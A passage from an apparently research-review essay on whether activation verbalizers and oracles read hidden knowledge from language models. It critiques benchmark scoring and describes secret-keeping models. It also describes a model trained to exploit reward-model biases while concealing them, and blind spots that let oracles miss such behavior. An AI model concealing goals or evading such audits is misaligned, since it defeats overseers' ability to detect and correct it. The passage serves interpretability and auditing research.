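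They take this as evidence that LIT answers from its own knowledge. It does show that LIT fails to report what the target learned from the biographies, but "Pakistan" could still have come from the target. The target was an ordinary Llama before fine-tuning, so it presumably associated the name with Pakistan, and 500 texts about a Frenchman called Mohammad Aziz may not have erased that association. LIT could be reading an association that both models learned in their original training. The label swap can't distinguish this from LIT guessing from the name.

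The 0.94 is also oddly high, because LIT scored only 0.72 on the same labels when it read the target trained on them. If LIT were reading the biographies, it should have answered "Pakistan" more often for a target that had learned that Mohammad Aziz is from Pakistan than for one that had learned he is from France. The difference has no obvious explanation, but it is further evidence against the biographies determining LIT's answers.

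### Successes that came from the scoring

Patchscopes seemed to do better on the Shuffled people. It scored 0.24 on sports and 0.27 on board games, both significantly above the text reader's 0.03 and 0.00. But as in feature extraction, Li and colleagues gave Patchscopes 32 attempts per question, one for each layer of the verbalizer, and the text reader only one. Suppose that each output has a probability *p* of containing the answer by luck, and that the outputs are independent. The chance of at least one hit is then

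1 − (1 − *p*)³²

For *p* = 0.01, this is about 0.28. A method that guesses the right game once in a hundred attempts would therefore match Patchscopes' score. Outputs from neighboring layers are probably similar, so the extra attempts would help less than they do in this calculation.

To measure the effect, Li and colleagues gave the text reader the same advantage. They sampled 32 answers per question from an instruction-tuned Llama, with a different random seed each time, and again counted a question as answered correctly if any of the 32 was right.

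| Attribute (Shuffled) | Patchscopes, any of 32 layers | Text reader, any of 32 samples |
|---|---|---|
| Country | 0.09 | 0.03 |
| Food | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Drink | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| Music genre | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| Sport | 0.24 | 0.19 |
| Board game | 0.27 | 0.19 |

The text reader's scores rise and fall with those of Patchscopes, even though the reader had no activations. Both do best on sports and board games, where a few popular answers cover many people, and both fail on food and drink, where there are very many possible answers. Patchscopes scores slightly higher, which Li and colleagues attribute to the reader's long-winded answers. With 72 people, the difference is about four people on sports and six on board games.

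String matching can also produce false positives. It counted one Patchscopes answer for Fantasy on Ministral as correct, but the matched text was part of a longer word.

### A verbalizer that has learned the fantasy world

If LIT failed on Fantasy because it lacked the vocabulary, teaching it the vocabulary should help. Li and colleagues created a larger Fantasy set with 200 people and at most ten values for each attribute. They trained the target on all 200 people and the verbalizer on 160 of them, using the same kind of biographies and interviews, and then gave the verbalizer LIT training. They tested it on the other 40, so its training had covered the fantasy world's countries and dishes but not the people in the questions. For comparison, they also trained a probe for each attribute on activations for the 160 people, taken from the last token of "My name is x" at layer 15.

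They then tested the reverse case, in which the verbalizer knew more than the target. The same verbalizer read the original Llama's activations on names that the verbalizer knew. The original Llama had not been trained on the fantasy texts. In the table, "trained target" means the model that had learned about all 200 people, and "original target" means the original Llama.

| Attribute | Trained target's own recall | Probe, trained target | LIT, trained target | LIT, original target | Patchscopes, trained target | Patchscopes, original target |
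|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.24 |
| Food | 0.91 | 0.38 | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.38 |
| Drink | 0.78 | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.28 | 0.33 | 0.34 |
| Music genre | 0.79 | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.47 | 0.42 |
| Sport | 0.97 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.26 | 0.34 | 0.35 |
| Board game | 0.79 | 0.20 | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.43 | 0.50 |
| Average | 0.74 | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.27 | 0.35 | 0.37 |

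On the original target, which has no information about these people, a verbalizer that always picks from the list of possible answers will still be right some of the time. If there are *k* values, a random choice is right with probability 1/*k*, no matter how common each value is. That is 0.10 with ten values and higher with fewer. Always naming the most common value does at least as well and could do much better. Li and colleagues argue that a faithful verbalizer should score zero on this target, in which case the actual scores, from 0.12 to 0.50, would mean that the verbalizer was reporting its own knowledge. But zero is the right benchmark only for a verbalizer that declines to answer or keeps naming things outside the list.

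By this benchmark, LIT's 0.12 on countries is what guessing would produce. Its other scores on the original target, from 0.23 to 0.45, are too high for random choices among ten equally likely values. The verbalizer could have reached them by favoring common values or by recalling facts about people it had learned about. But it can't have been reliably recovering names from the activations and looking up the answers. Before LIT training, it could recall 93% of these people's favorite foods and 97% of their sports, so it should then have scored far more than 0.45 on foods and 0.26 on sports. Any-layer scoring could explain all of Patchscopes' scores, since five independent guesses from a list of ten include the right answer 41% of the time, and Patchscopes has 32 attempts.

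The results on the trained target have a similar problem. LIT went from zero on the first Fantasy set to an average of 0.24, which Li and colleagues suggest has more to do with shared knowledge than with accurate reading. However, the verbalizer had not been trained on text about the 40 people in this test. It shared with the target only the list of values and how common each one was. A score clearly above the best achievable by guessing would therefore have been good evidence that it was reading information from the target. Whether 0.24 is above that level depends on how evenly the values are distributed. If one dish is the correct answer a quarter of the time, always naming it scores 0.25. The probe's results have the same problem, because it could have learned the most common values from its 160 training examples. A control task with randomly reassigned labels would show how well the probe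 can score from that alone.

The most useful comparison is between the two targets. If facts were passing from the target to the verbalizer, LIT should score higher with the target that has them. The target's knowledge made no visible difference, as LIT averaged 0.24 with the trained target and 0.27 with the original, and Patchscopes averaged 0.35 and 0.37. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the verbalizer had knowledge of the people in only one of the tests, which may have helped it with the original target. Using the same 40 people for both targets would fix this.

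### Activation oracles on the Shuffled people

These failures concern Patchscopes and LIT. Karvonen and colleagues report that activation oracles can recover biographical knowledge that a model learned in fine-tuning and that doesn't appear in the input. Li and colleagues' data was not public, so Karvonen and colleagues rebuilt the Shuffled version with the original team's guidance. The rebuilt set has 100 people and 50,000 texts. They first generated attributes that fit the names, then shuffled each attribute separately. In their example, Ahmed Hassan of Egypt, who likes koshari, becomes an Italian who likes jollof rice.

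The target again reads "My name is" followed by a name, and the oracle gets an open question such as "What is this person's favorite food?" On the open-weight models (Qwen3-8B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.3 70B), accuracy was about 5% for an untrained oracle and about 14% for one with the full training. On Claude Haiku 3.5, accuracy was 35%. None of the oracles had seen the biographies.

The setup differs from Li and colleagues' in several ways that could raise the score. The oracles' training was much more varied than LIT's. The targets also learned their facts in a different format, with each training example pairing a user message of "Name:" and a name with a reply containing a whole biography or interview. This teaches the target to start producing facts right after reading a bare name, so it may already be retrieving them by the end of "My name is Ahmed Hassan". Li and colleagues' targets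 learned from the texts without this prompt. Any-layer scoring did not contribute to the score here, because the oracle inserts the activations at one fixed layer, but the scoring did accept some synonyms, such as "hockey" for "ice hockey".

The 14% accuracy still has to be compared with what guessing would score. Shuffling breaks the link between names and attributes but doesn't change how common each attribute is. Karvonen and colleagues mention that often only three to five of the 100 people share a value, so always naming one of those values would score 3 to 5%. A popular sport or board game could be much more common. Training also teaches an oracle to answer briefly and pick plausible values, so part of the rise from 5 to 14% could be better guessing, and the untrained oracle isn't a sufficient control.

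Guessing is a less likely explanation for the 35% on Claude Haiku 3.5. The most common values would have to cover more than a third of the people on average, across attributes that include food and drink, which seems unlikely. This is therefore probably the best evidence from PersonaQA that a verbalizer can read learned facts. Varied training wasn't the reason, since all the training mixtures did about equally well on this model. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that Haiku may have learned the facts differently, or that differences in how they trained its oracles may have mattered, such as updating all of Haiku's weights but only giving the open-weight models small trainable add-ons.

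The two sets of results are mostly compatible. On Qwen3-8B, an oracle trained only on Pan and colleagues' questions, and so the one most like LIT, also did poorly on PersonaQA. Adding the classification tasks and especially the prediction of nearby text to the training brought large gains. Li and colleagues showed that two particular verbalizers fail, but others may still succeed. The results do conflict with their broader suggestion that a verbalizer may need training on the same data as its target, which is too strong if the Haiku result isn't guesswork.

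Karvonen and colleagues also found signs that the targets' knowledge is fragile. The targets answered more than 80% of open questions correctly, but only about 55% of yes-or-no questions such as "Is Maria Silva's favorite sport hockey?", where guessing scores 50%. They think the activations may not robustly represent the facts, which would limit any verbalizer. But the oracles for Llama and Qwen did better on the yes-or-no questions than the targets. Perhaps an oracle can use information that the target fails to use in this format. If so, the target's accuracy is not a reliable upper limit on a verbalizer's accuracy.

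The oracles did better with the activations of the whole sentence than with only the activation at the end of the name. But they did better with a single activation when recovering a secret word that a model had learned to hide.

### Running the oracle without activations

A simple way to measure guessing is to ask the oracle the same question without activations, so that any correct answer must come from the question and the oracle's own weights. If the oracle succeeds without activations, its success with them is no evidence that it read anything from them. Failure without activations proves little, as the example of the famous athlete showed.

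Qwen3-32B has information about subjects that the Chinese government censors, but it often refuses to discuss them or gives false answers. In one test, researchers prompted it about the persecution of Falun Gong, the events at Tiananmen Square in 1989 and the detention camps for Uyghurs in Xinjiang. They then asked an activation oracle whether the model was hiding something and, if so, what. The oracle distinguished these topics from harmless ones every time.

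However, the oracle is itself a fine-tuned Qwen3, so it has learned the same facts as the target and can infer from the topic alone that something is missing. An ordinary copy of Qwen that read the transcript did about as well on most prompts, and it gave more detail about the Uyghurs and Falun Gong. The oracle revealed censored information even more readily without activations than with them, apparently because training it to answer all kinds of questions had weakened its own tendency to censor. Three prompts are too few to measure the size of this effect, but they show that the oracle didn't need access to the target to reveal the information.

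On PersonaQA, running the oracle without activations would show how well it can guess, which depends on how the question is worded. If the question is "What is this person's favorite food?", the oracle can guess only from how popular different foods are, but if it is "What is Maria Silva's favorite food?", the oracle can also use the name. Karvonen and colleagues give examples of both wordings.

A stricter control would keep the activations but take them from the model before fine-tuning:

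gain = accuracy on the fine-tuned target − accuracy on the original model

Both models receive "My name is Ahmed Hassan" as input, so the oracle can recover the name and whatever the original model associates with it from either one. The original model lacks only the biography. If the oracle names jollof rice more often for the fine-tuned target, the difference must come from the fine-tuning. Li and colleagues ran a similar test with the original Llama, but their verbalizer already had information about the people.

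### Keeping only the questions on which models disagree

Training the target on facts about invented people guarantees that it knows something the verbalizer doesn't, but a model may store facts from a few hundred synthetic texts differently from facts it learned in its original training. The alternative is to find real questions on which existing models differ. Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) did this in *Masked by Consensus*, using probes instead of verbalizers. They tested whether a model's activations predict if its answer will be right, and whether they predict this better than another model's activations do.

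Their probes read the activation at the last token of a question, before the model has answered. One probe reads the target's activations, while others read the activations of different models that have received the same question. All of them learn to predict whether the target will answer correctly. The measure of privileged information is

gap = AUC with the target's activations − AUC with the best other model's activations

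The main targets were Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B. The questions came from three sets that test factual recall (Mintaka, TriviaQA and HotpotQA) and two that test mathematics (MATH and GSM1K).

On the full sets, the target's own activations did not reliably predict its success better than other models' activations did. Only Gemma's had a clear lead on factual questions. When other models' activations were used to predict Llama's and Qwen's success, Gemma's were also usually the best, so they may simply represent questions better.

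Ashuach and colleagues suspected that the models' agreement was hiding a difference. Any two of the models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematical ones. A probe that detects whether Gemma knows an answer will therefore usually be right about Llama too, without any access to Llama. So they kept training the probes on all questions but tested them only on those that one model got right and the other got wrong. For Gemma and Llama, this left 1,592 of 10,000 HotpotQA questions. They didn't train on these questions alone because the two models' results are opposites there, so a probe could have learned to detect Gemma's success and predict the reverse for Llama.

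On these questions, the target's own activations gave a significant advantage for all three models on all three factual sets, but none for mathematics. The factual advantage was near zero in early layers, became reliable about 25 to 40% of the way through the model and grew from there. This fits the idea that a model gradually retrieves what it has learned about a subject, and models differ in what they have learned. The difficulty of a mathematical problem seems to depend more on the problem itself, which is available to every model. On GSM1K, other models' activations did better than the target's at most depths.

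The factual advantage is small. In a larger comparison that added Qwen3-32B, the biggest average gap was 0.034, for Gemma on TriviaQA. Ashuach and colleagues report that this closes 6.8% of the distance between the best other model and a perfect score. The best other model must therefore have had an AUC of about 0.50, which is no better than chance, and Gemma's own activations about 0.53. Gaps for the best single layer were as large as 0.081.

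Selecting disagreements also puts the other models at a disadvantage. Whenever the target is right, the other model is wrong, so anything a probe has learned about the other model's own success makes its predictions about the target worse. The gap includes both this penalty and the signal in the target's activations, so it overstates the signal. The gap is still evidence of privileged information, because the penalty only exists if a model's activations contain information about what that model knows.

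A probe of this kind predicts only whether an answer will be right, whereas a verbalizer would have to give the answer. The same way of selecting questions would work for verbalizers too, as Li and colleagues propose. PersonaQA-Shuffled is in effect an artificial set of disagreements, in which the target has learned "France" but the verbalizer would predict "Pakistan" from its own training. LIT nearly always gave the answer that fit the verbalizer's training. Natural disagreements are easiest to find between models from different families, but LIT's accuracy on feature extraction collapsed when Ministral read Llama's activations. A useful pair of models would need to have learned different facts but represent them similarly enough for one to read the other's activations.

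## Naming an unstated person, a secret word or a hidden goal

A question about someone's favorite food narrows the answer to foods, which makes a lucky guess more likely. In other tasks, the verbalizer must name something the input leaves out, such as the person a description fits, the word a model is hiding or the goal it is pursuing. Li and colleagues tried two tasks other than question answering with the PersonaQA people and again found little sign that verbalizers read what the target had learned. Researchers who trained targets to keep secrets got better results.

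### When a name becomes a known person

Li and colleagues adapted the first task, entity resolution, from Patchscopes. The goal is to find the layer at which a model connects a name to a person it knows about. When a model reads "Mohammad Aziz", its first layers represent little more than the words, and later layers may add what the model has learned about him. The researcher pastes the name's activation from one layer of the target model into the same layer of the verbalizer. The verbalizer's prompt lists a few other names, each followed by a description such as a country, and ends with a slot for the pasted activation. If the verbalizer continues the pattern, it describes the person whose activation was pasted. Repeating this for each layer should show where the description first becomes correct.

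Li and colleagues used PersonaQA-Shuffled, where the attributes don't fit the names, and tested the first ten layers. Each model was either an ordinary instruction-tuned Llama or a Llama trained on the shuffled biographies. The table gives the average accuracy over the six attributes.

| Target | Verbalizer | Layer 1 | Layer 5 | Layer 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Ordinary | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
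| Trained | Ordinary | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Ordinary | Trained | not reported | not reported | not reported |
| Trained | Trained | 0.31 | 0.35 | 0.19 |

The ordinary verbalizer was no more accurate with the trained target than with the ordinary one, so its answers reflected nothing the target had learned. Accuracy rose only when the verbalizer had also learned the facts. Li and colleagues conclude that the verbalizer supplies most or all of the knowledge.

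The third row, where only the verbalizer was trained on the facts, is the decisive test of this conclusion. Li and colleagues write that this pairing scored about the same as two ordinary models, but their table contains no such result. The table's caption names the reverse pairing, a trained target with an ordinary verbalizer, which matches the numbers, so they probably swapped the two models in the text. The error matters because the result they describe would contradict their conclusion. If a verbalizer trained on the facts had scored only 0.02 with an ordinary target, its training alone would not have been enough, and the 0.31 would have depended on the target.

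The scores at different layers also support this conclusion. At layer 1, the target has hardly begun to process the name, so its activation is unlikely to contain a favorite food. Accuracy is still 0.31, so the verbalizer's remaining layers must be looking up most of the facts. If the verbalizer were reading facts that the target had retrieved, accuracy should increase with depth, but it falls to 0.19 at layers 9 and 10. The PersonaQA-Fantasy test, which did pair an untrained target with a trained verbalizer, supports the same conclusion because the target's knowledge made no visible difference.

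The task can't show at which layer the target recognizes someone, because a verbalizer that has learned about the person can itself recognize the name, whichever layer the activation came from.

### Naming a person from a description

In the second task, the input lists a person's country, hobby, favorite food and other attributes, then ends with "Their name is", without giving the name. Li and colleagues pasted the activation into the prompt "The person's name is x", again at the same layer, and tested layers 20 to 31. The models had learned either the original biographies or the shuffled ones.

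When both models had learned the shuffled facts, the verbalizer gave the full name in 15 to 19% of cases, depending on the layer. When the target had learned the shuffled facts but the verbalizer had learned the original ones, the verbalizer never gave the full name.

The mismatched pair did better when Li and colleagues accepted either part of a name. Its accuracy was between 0.01 and 0.06 for most of the layers tested, then rose to 0.14 at layers 30 and 31. This is because the input ends with "Their name is", so the target is about to write a first name, and its last few layers hold an almost finished representation of that word. The verbalizer comes from the same original Llama, so if it receives an activation from layer 30 at its own layer 30, its last layers can complete the target's computation and write the first name. It then has to produce the surname itself, because the target had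 computed only the next word.

This gives the same information as letting the target write one more word. Under Li and colleagues' stricter definition, the name isn't privileged, since anyone can get it by prompting. They found that the score dropped to zero without "Their name is". They recommend the logit lens for following how a model arrives at a name. It converts an intermediate activation directly into scores for the next word.

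They also conclude that a clean test needs two models that don't share parameters. Otherwise, a verbalizer that continues the target's computation looks the same as one that reads and reports it. Such a test is hard to run, because both LIT and Patchscopes did badly between Llama and Ministral even on questions about currencies and sports. Using separate models also wouldn't be sufficient, because a verbalizer from another family that had learned the biographies could recover the attributes from the activation and supply the name from its own knowledge. Ruling this out again requires a target without the facts and a verbalizer with them, and Li and colleagues don't report that pairing for this task either.

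### Models trained to keep a secret

In a secret-keeping task, researchers fine-tune a target model to use a piece of information without revealing it, and the verbalizer has to name that information. If the verbalizer is made from the model as it was before fine-tuning, its own weights don't contain the secret. Karvonen and colleagues tested activation oracles this way on three sets of models that Cywiński and colleagues had built.

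The Taboo set has 20 copies of Gemma 2 9B. Each copy hints at a different word, such as "moon" or "gold", but never says it, and the word doesn't appear in its training data either. In the second set, copies of Gemma give answers that suit a user of one gender but deny knowing the user's gender. The third set uses Llama 3.3 70B models that follow hidden instructions written in base64.

For Taboo, the target model is prompted with "This is a demand, not a request. What is the word?" and gives a harmless reply. The oracle receives the activations from this prompt, along with the question "What is the secret word in this text?" The prompt doesn't contain the word, so text inversion can't recover it. Any one guess is correct for only one of the 20 models, so an oracle that ignored the activations would be right at most 5% of the time on average.

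Karvonen and colleagues compared the oracle with the best of Cywiński and colleagues' white-box methods, which inspect the target's internals, and black-box methods, which only prompt it. The best white-box methods used the logit lens for the secret words and hidden instructions. For gender, they used sparse autoencoders, which break an activation down into a sum of learned features. The best black-box method had the target complete a user's message that began with words such as "The secret is".

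The oracle named the Taboo word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best competing white-box method. On the hidden instructions, the oracle scored 59% and the best competing white-box method scored 52%. The oracle also beat the white-box methods on gender, and it matched or exceeded the best black-box method on two of the three tasks. According to Anthropic, the exception was the hidden instructions, which prompting could get the target to reveal. Success on that task is therefore weak evidence of privileged information.

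These scores depend on settings that an auditor who doesn't know the secret would find difficult to choose. An oracle trained only on Pan and colleagues' questions scored 4.4% on Taboo when given the activations from the whole prompt, and 21.6% when given a single activation from the point where the assistant's reply begins. Choosing a different token improved its score as much as switching to the fully trained oracle did. On gender, where guessing scores 50%, the same kind of oracle scored 91% with the best learning rate and 65% with the second best. Karvonen and colleagues could see which settings worked because they knew the secrets.

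Prompts that ask for a hint make the task easier, but they bring back text inversion, because an oracle could reconstruct the clue and solve it. In *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, Bersia and Gaintseva (2026) trained copies of Qwen3-8B to hide one of five words (leaf, moon, wave, flag or book). When the copies gave hints, an oracle trained on the original Qwen3-8B recovered the exact word 93% of the time. As a control, they replaced every copy's reply with the same neutral sentences, such as "I understand." This made the text identical for all five words, so any difference in the oracle's answers had to come from the copies' weights.

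Bersia and Gaintseva say recovery was still strong in this condition for the copies trained to give hints. In one example, the oracle gave the hidden word a probability of 0.31, compared with 0.63 in an example with hints. But the result is fragile, because when a copy hid two words at once, the oracle gave each a probability below about 0.01 from the neutral replies.

### Finding a hidden goal

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* introduced a harder version of the task, in which the secret is a goal. The researchers trained a model to be misaligned and gave it to four teams who knew neither the goal nor how the model had been trained. Three teams found the goal, with methods that included sparse autoencoders, prompt-based attacks and analysis of the training data.

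Fraser-Taliente and colleagues repeated the exercise with an automated auditor and an NLA. Their target is a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that first learned from invented documents about a supposed Oxford study. The study lists 52 biases of reward models, the models that score a language model's answers during training. One is a preference for recipes that contain chocolate. Further training taught the target to act on 47 of the biases while hiding this.

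The auditor is an agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6 that can question the target and examine it with various tools. It wins only if it establishes that the target knows about these biases as a documented phenomenon, so noticing the chocolate isn't enough.

Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that, without access to the target's training data, auditors with an NLA won 12 to 15% of the time, while those without one won less than 3%, even with other interpretability tools. In a typical win, the auditor asks for a recipe, gets one with chocolate and applies the NLA to the reply. Some of the NLA's descriptions label the behavior as a known reward-model bias.

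The NLA helped auditors connect the habits with their cause, but it didn't significantly increase the number of habits they found. It also didn't help auditors who could search only the first-stage training data, which contained the invented documents. Those auditors often searched for "reward model" and found the Oxford study almost immediately.

The source of the NLA's descriptions is less clear than the source of an oracle's answer about a Taboo word. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained the NLA on generic text, but they started it from the misaligned model, so the verbalizer's weights already contained knowledge of the Oxford study. The verbalizer may have recovered only the chocolate recipe from the activation and filled in the rest from its weights, just as LIT may have recovered "New Zealand" and filled in the dollar. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues interpret the result as NLA training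 eliciting latent knowledge in the model. The difference may not matter to an auditor, because the target also learned anything the verbalizer learned before its NLA training. But knowledge stored in the verbalizer's weights doesn't show that the target's activations represented reward models while it wrote the recipe.

Two details suggest that the activations contribute. First, the descriptions mention reward-model bias most often at the token where the assistant's reply begins. Second, the descriptions vary by layer. NLAs trained on a layer just before the middle of the model mention reward models, while those trained on a layer two-thirds of the way through mention particular biases but not reward models. If the verbalizer simply recalled the study whenever it recognized a biased answer, it should do so at both depths. A cleaner test would be to initialize the NLA from an ordinary Haiku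 3.5 and apply it to the misaligned one. Researchers could also apply the existing NLA to an ordinary Haiku given a request for a chocolate recipe.

### Traces of narrow fine-tuning

All these secrets come from fine-tuning on a narrow behavior, which may make them unusually easy to read. Minder and colleagues showed that such training leaves readable patterns in the activations, often strongest in the first few tokens. Karvonen and colleagues cite this work and, to reduce the problem, used Taboo and gender models whose training data was 90% ordinary chat.

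Another of their tasks shows how much such a trace can reveal. They trained six models, based on Qwen3-8B and Gemma 2 9B, to give risky financial advice, encourage dangerous sports or give bad medical advice. Half of the training data was ordinary chat. Each model then read a request for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist. For the first ten tokens, they subtracted the original model's activations from the fine-tuned model's. They gave the differences to the oracle and asked it to describe what was happening in the text. An agent built on GPT-5 used ten of the oracle's answers to form a hypothesis about the fine-tuning, and could test it by talking to the original and fine-tuned models.

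The agent scored 2 out of 5 on average, the score for identifying the subject of the training, such as finance. A method designed for such differences, which combines Patchscopes with steering, scored the same. Higher scores required the agent to notice that something was wrong with the model, and only one of the six models was clearly misaligned outside its narrow subject.

Both models read the same request for a joke, so text inversion cannot explain how an oracle infers finance from it. This is a very good feature of the design, but it depends on training having changed the activations even on a prompt unrelated to money. The oracle's contribution also seems modest, since agents that could only talk to the models did just slightly worse.

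Bersia and Gaintseva measured the traces with probes. They had 20 fine-tuned copies of Qwen3-8B, four for each word. Two of the four were trained to give hints and two to refuse, and one of each kind had ordinary chat as half of its training data. The probe had to identify the hidden word, or recognize the original model, from the average activation over a reply. It was right more than 98% of the time, even when the copies answered unrelated questions such as "What is 15 times 27?" Guessing would be right 17% of the time. But the training and test examples came from the same copies, so the probe may partly have learned to recognize individual copies, as Bersia and Gaintseva point out.

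An oracle can't always put into words a trace that a probe can detect. Fornasiere, Menon and colleagues gave unrelated prompts to the Gemma-based Taboo models, and none of their oracles recovered any of the hidden words. Oracles therefore seem to succeed on Taboo only when the target is playing the game. This makes the task somewhat less artificial than the probe results suggest, because the oracle isn't just reading a permanent label.

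The objection still limits what we can conclude from the scores about natural behavior. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that realistic training changes a model in many ways at once, while their models differ from the original in only a few. A goal that developed gradually during varied training might leave no single strong trace. A score of 21% on Taboo shows that an oracle can name something absent from the text, but we can infer little from it about how often the oracle would name such a goal.

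### Blind spots in oracles

Karvonen and colleagues could train their oracles on original models that lacked the secret. An auditor may not have such a model, because some behaviors appear during the first stage of training and others may build up over several stages. Fornasiere and colleagues therefore tested oracles trained on a model that already had the behavior.

The researchers used OLMo 2 models with about a billion parameters. One family of models had a preference for Italian food and the other had a fixation on military submarines. Each family had seven versions, produced by different training methods. The researchers trained three oracles, one each on an Italian-food model, a submarine model and a neutral model, and used all three to read both families' activations on generic prompts.

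The Italian-food oracle consistently detected the food preference less often than the other two oracles, and the submarine oracle likewise detected the submarine behavior less often. Each did about as well as the neutral oracle on the other family's behavior, so its training had not made it worse in general. The results were similar when the oracles received differences between two models' activations.

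Bersia and Gaintseva found the same effect with their five words. On copies trained to give hints, with no ordinary chat in the training data, an oracle trained on the original model recovered the exact word 94% of the time, compared with 71% for oracles trained on a copy with a different word and only 35% for those trained on a copy with the same word. When Claude Sonnet also accepted close associates, such as "tree" for "leaf", the figures were 99%, 86% and 51%. All the oracles were less accurate on copies trained to refuse, and the differences between them were smaller.

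One possible explanation is that an oracle built from a model that hides a word inherits the tendency not to say it. This could explain the result of a further test by Fornasiere and colleagues on the Taboo models, where each oracle started from a model that was hiding a word and did worst on that model. It doesn't explain Bersia and Gaintseva's results, because their oracles all started from the original Qwen3-8B and differed only in which model supplied the training activations.

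Fornasiere and colleagues suggest a different cause. They split the activation *a*(*p*) for a prompt *p* into the model's average activation *μ* and a deviation *d*(*p*) that depends on the prompt:

*a*(*p*) = *μ* + *d*(*p*)

The oracle's training questions are about the prompt's content, which affects only *d*(*p*). No correct answer depends on *μ*, so the oracle learns to ignore it. The oracle also learns to ignore a preference for Italian food if the model has that preference throughout the oracle's training. If the preference appears only in a later copy of the model, the oracle has not learned to ignore it and can report it.

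Bersia and Gaintseva's measurements inside the oracles fit this account. When the replies gave hints, a probe on an oracle's late activations could distinguish the five words at least 93% of the time, whichever model the oracle had been trained on. The information had reached the oracle, but the oracle didn't produce the right word. Removing the changes that training had made to layers 18 to 23 raised the probability of the hidden word by a factor of 1.5 to 3.

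An auditor can't use the oracle's confidence to spot wrong answers. With one set of hints, the oracle trained on the "leaf" copy gave its top guess an average probability of 0.86 but gave "leaf" only 0.28, so its confident answers were often wrong.

Bersia and Gaintseva also trained a copy to hide both "leaf" and "moon". The table shows the average probability that three oracles assigned to each word when this copy gave hints.

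| Model that supplied the oracle's training activations | "Leaf" | "Moon" |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.060 | 0.320 |
| Copy hiding "leaf" | 0.011 | 0.239 |
| Copy hiding "moon" | 0.069 | 0.143 |

They write that each specialized oracle gives its own word a lower probability than the other word, but their figures show this only for the "leaf" oracle, since all three oracles give "moon" the higher probability. Comparing the specialized oracles with the first row does show the blind spot. The "leaf" oracle reduces the probability of "leaf" by about four-fifths and that of "moon" by a quarter. The "moon" oracle reduces the probability of "moon" by more than half and doesn't reduce that of "leaf".

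Fornasiere and colleagues acknowledge that these tests are close to a worst case, because the models fully express the behavior before the oracle's training begins. The NLA result also shows that a verbalizer built from a model with a hidden goal can sometimes name it. Training rewards an NLA for mentioning anything that helps rebuild the activation, whether or not anyone asks about it. But its reconstructor could learn the average activation by itself, so describing a trait that is equally strong everywhere would do little to improve the reconstruction. Fornasiere and colleagues recommend that researchers also report how well an oracle does when they train it on the exact model they are auditing.

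### Why the two kinds of task gave different results

The contrast comes partly from the verbalizers, since Li and colleagues used Patchscopes for both of their tasks, while the secret-keeping results come from trained verbalizers. But training can't explain the whole contrast, which is also smaller than it looks. Activation oracles for open-weight models scored about 14% on PersonaQA-Shuffled, not far below the 21% on Taboo. The Taboo result is more convincing mainly because guessing can account for at most 5%.

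The tasks also differ in whether the target has to use the hidden information. A Taboo model needs its word to choose a hint or avoid saying it, so the word is probably active in its computation. A model that reads "Mohammad Aziz" doesn't need to recall his favorite food. The same difference appears within each task. In the unnamed-person task, a verbalizer that lacked the facts could recover only the first name, which the target was about to write. In the Taboo task, the oracles failed when the prompt was unrelated to the game.

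A secret-keeping model also has only one secret, which most of its specialized training examples reinforce. The PersonaQA target has to store 432 facts, six for each of 72 people, and no single change to its activations could represent them all.

Researchers could separate these explanations by running a Taboo-style test on the PersonaQA people. They would ask the trained target for a hint about Mohammad Aziz's favorite food, which would require it to use that fact. They would then replace its reply with a neutral sentence, so that the text contained no clue, and ask an oracle that had never seen the biographies to name the food. If the oracle did much better than it did with "My name is Mohammad Aziz", the earlier failures would be due more to the prompt than to the verbalizer.

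## Reading a model's reasoning while it is under way

The models in the secret-keeping tests were each fine-tuned to hide a single word or goal in every conversation. Ordinary models also do calculations, which change from one token to the next. This reasoning in progress is a good target because an intermediate result that a model has computed but not yet written appears in no text, so a verbalizer that names it can't have copied it.

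Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer, but they don't always compute each step as they write it. In *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT*, Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2026) studied this timing with arithmetic problems. An early version of the paper reports that models had solved one-step subproblems before they started writing, but carried out longer calculations as they wrote. What a verbalizer could find before the model starts writing therefore depends on the problem.

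A reader given only the input text can still reach the same result by solving the problem itself, so these tests need an input-only baseline too.

### How text inversion produces convincing answers

Suppose a model writes a sentence about modular arithmetic and then "Wait". A researcher gives an activation oracle the activation at "Wait" and asks what the model is uncertain about. The oracle answers that the model is uncertain about modular arithmetic. Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026) give this example in *Current activation oracles are hard to use* to explain why a correct answer may prove little, since anyone reading the transcript could have given it. The activation at "Wait" carries information about the preceding words, so the oracle may have recovered "modular arithmetic" from it and taken the idea of uncertainty from the question.

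Any method that reads activations can do this, including a probe. Oracles are especially likely to do it because about 600,000 of their million training examples involve predicting nearby text. Karvonen and colleagues call one training task "text inversion", and that task would be trivial if the oracle were given the text.

Vague answers make the problem worse. An answer such as "The model is uncertain about its calculations" is true of most reasoning about mathematics. Jakkli and colleagues questioned an oracle at 77 points in 33 pieces of reasoning about subjects such as geometry, physics and logic, and Claude Opus judged 49.4% of the answers vague or generic. More specific answers were often wrong. For a problem about ice cubes in a frying pan, the oracle said that the model was considering how many eggs two hens had laid. So the oracle doesn't always invert the text well either, since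 a good inversion would have mentioned ice.

### The same words in a different state

Jakkli and colleagues used the oracle that Karvonen and colleagues had released for Qwen3-32B, with activations from the model's middle layer. One of their tests keeps a stretch of reasoning fixed and changes the problem the target has read. They wrote 25 pairs of problems, each with a complete and an incomplete version. In one pair, the complete version gives a swimming pool's length and width, and the incomplete version gives only its floor area. They collected 54 short stretches of reasoning, such as "That means we only need to", that don't reveal which version the target had read.

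| Problem | Words at the tested point | Oracle reports missing information |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | The target's own | 59% |
| Incomplete | The target's own | 78% |
| Incomplete | Copied from reasoning about the complete problem | 57% |

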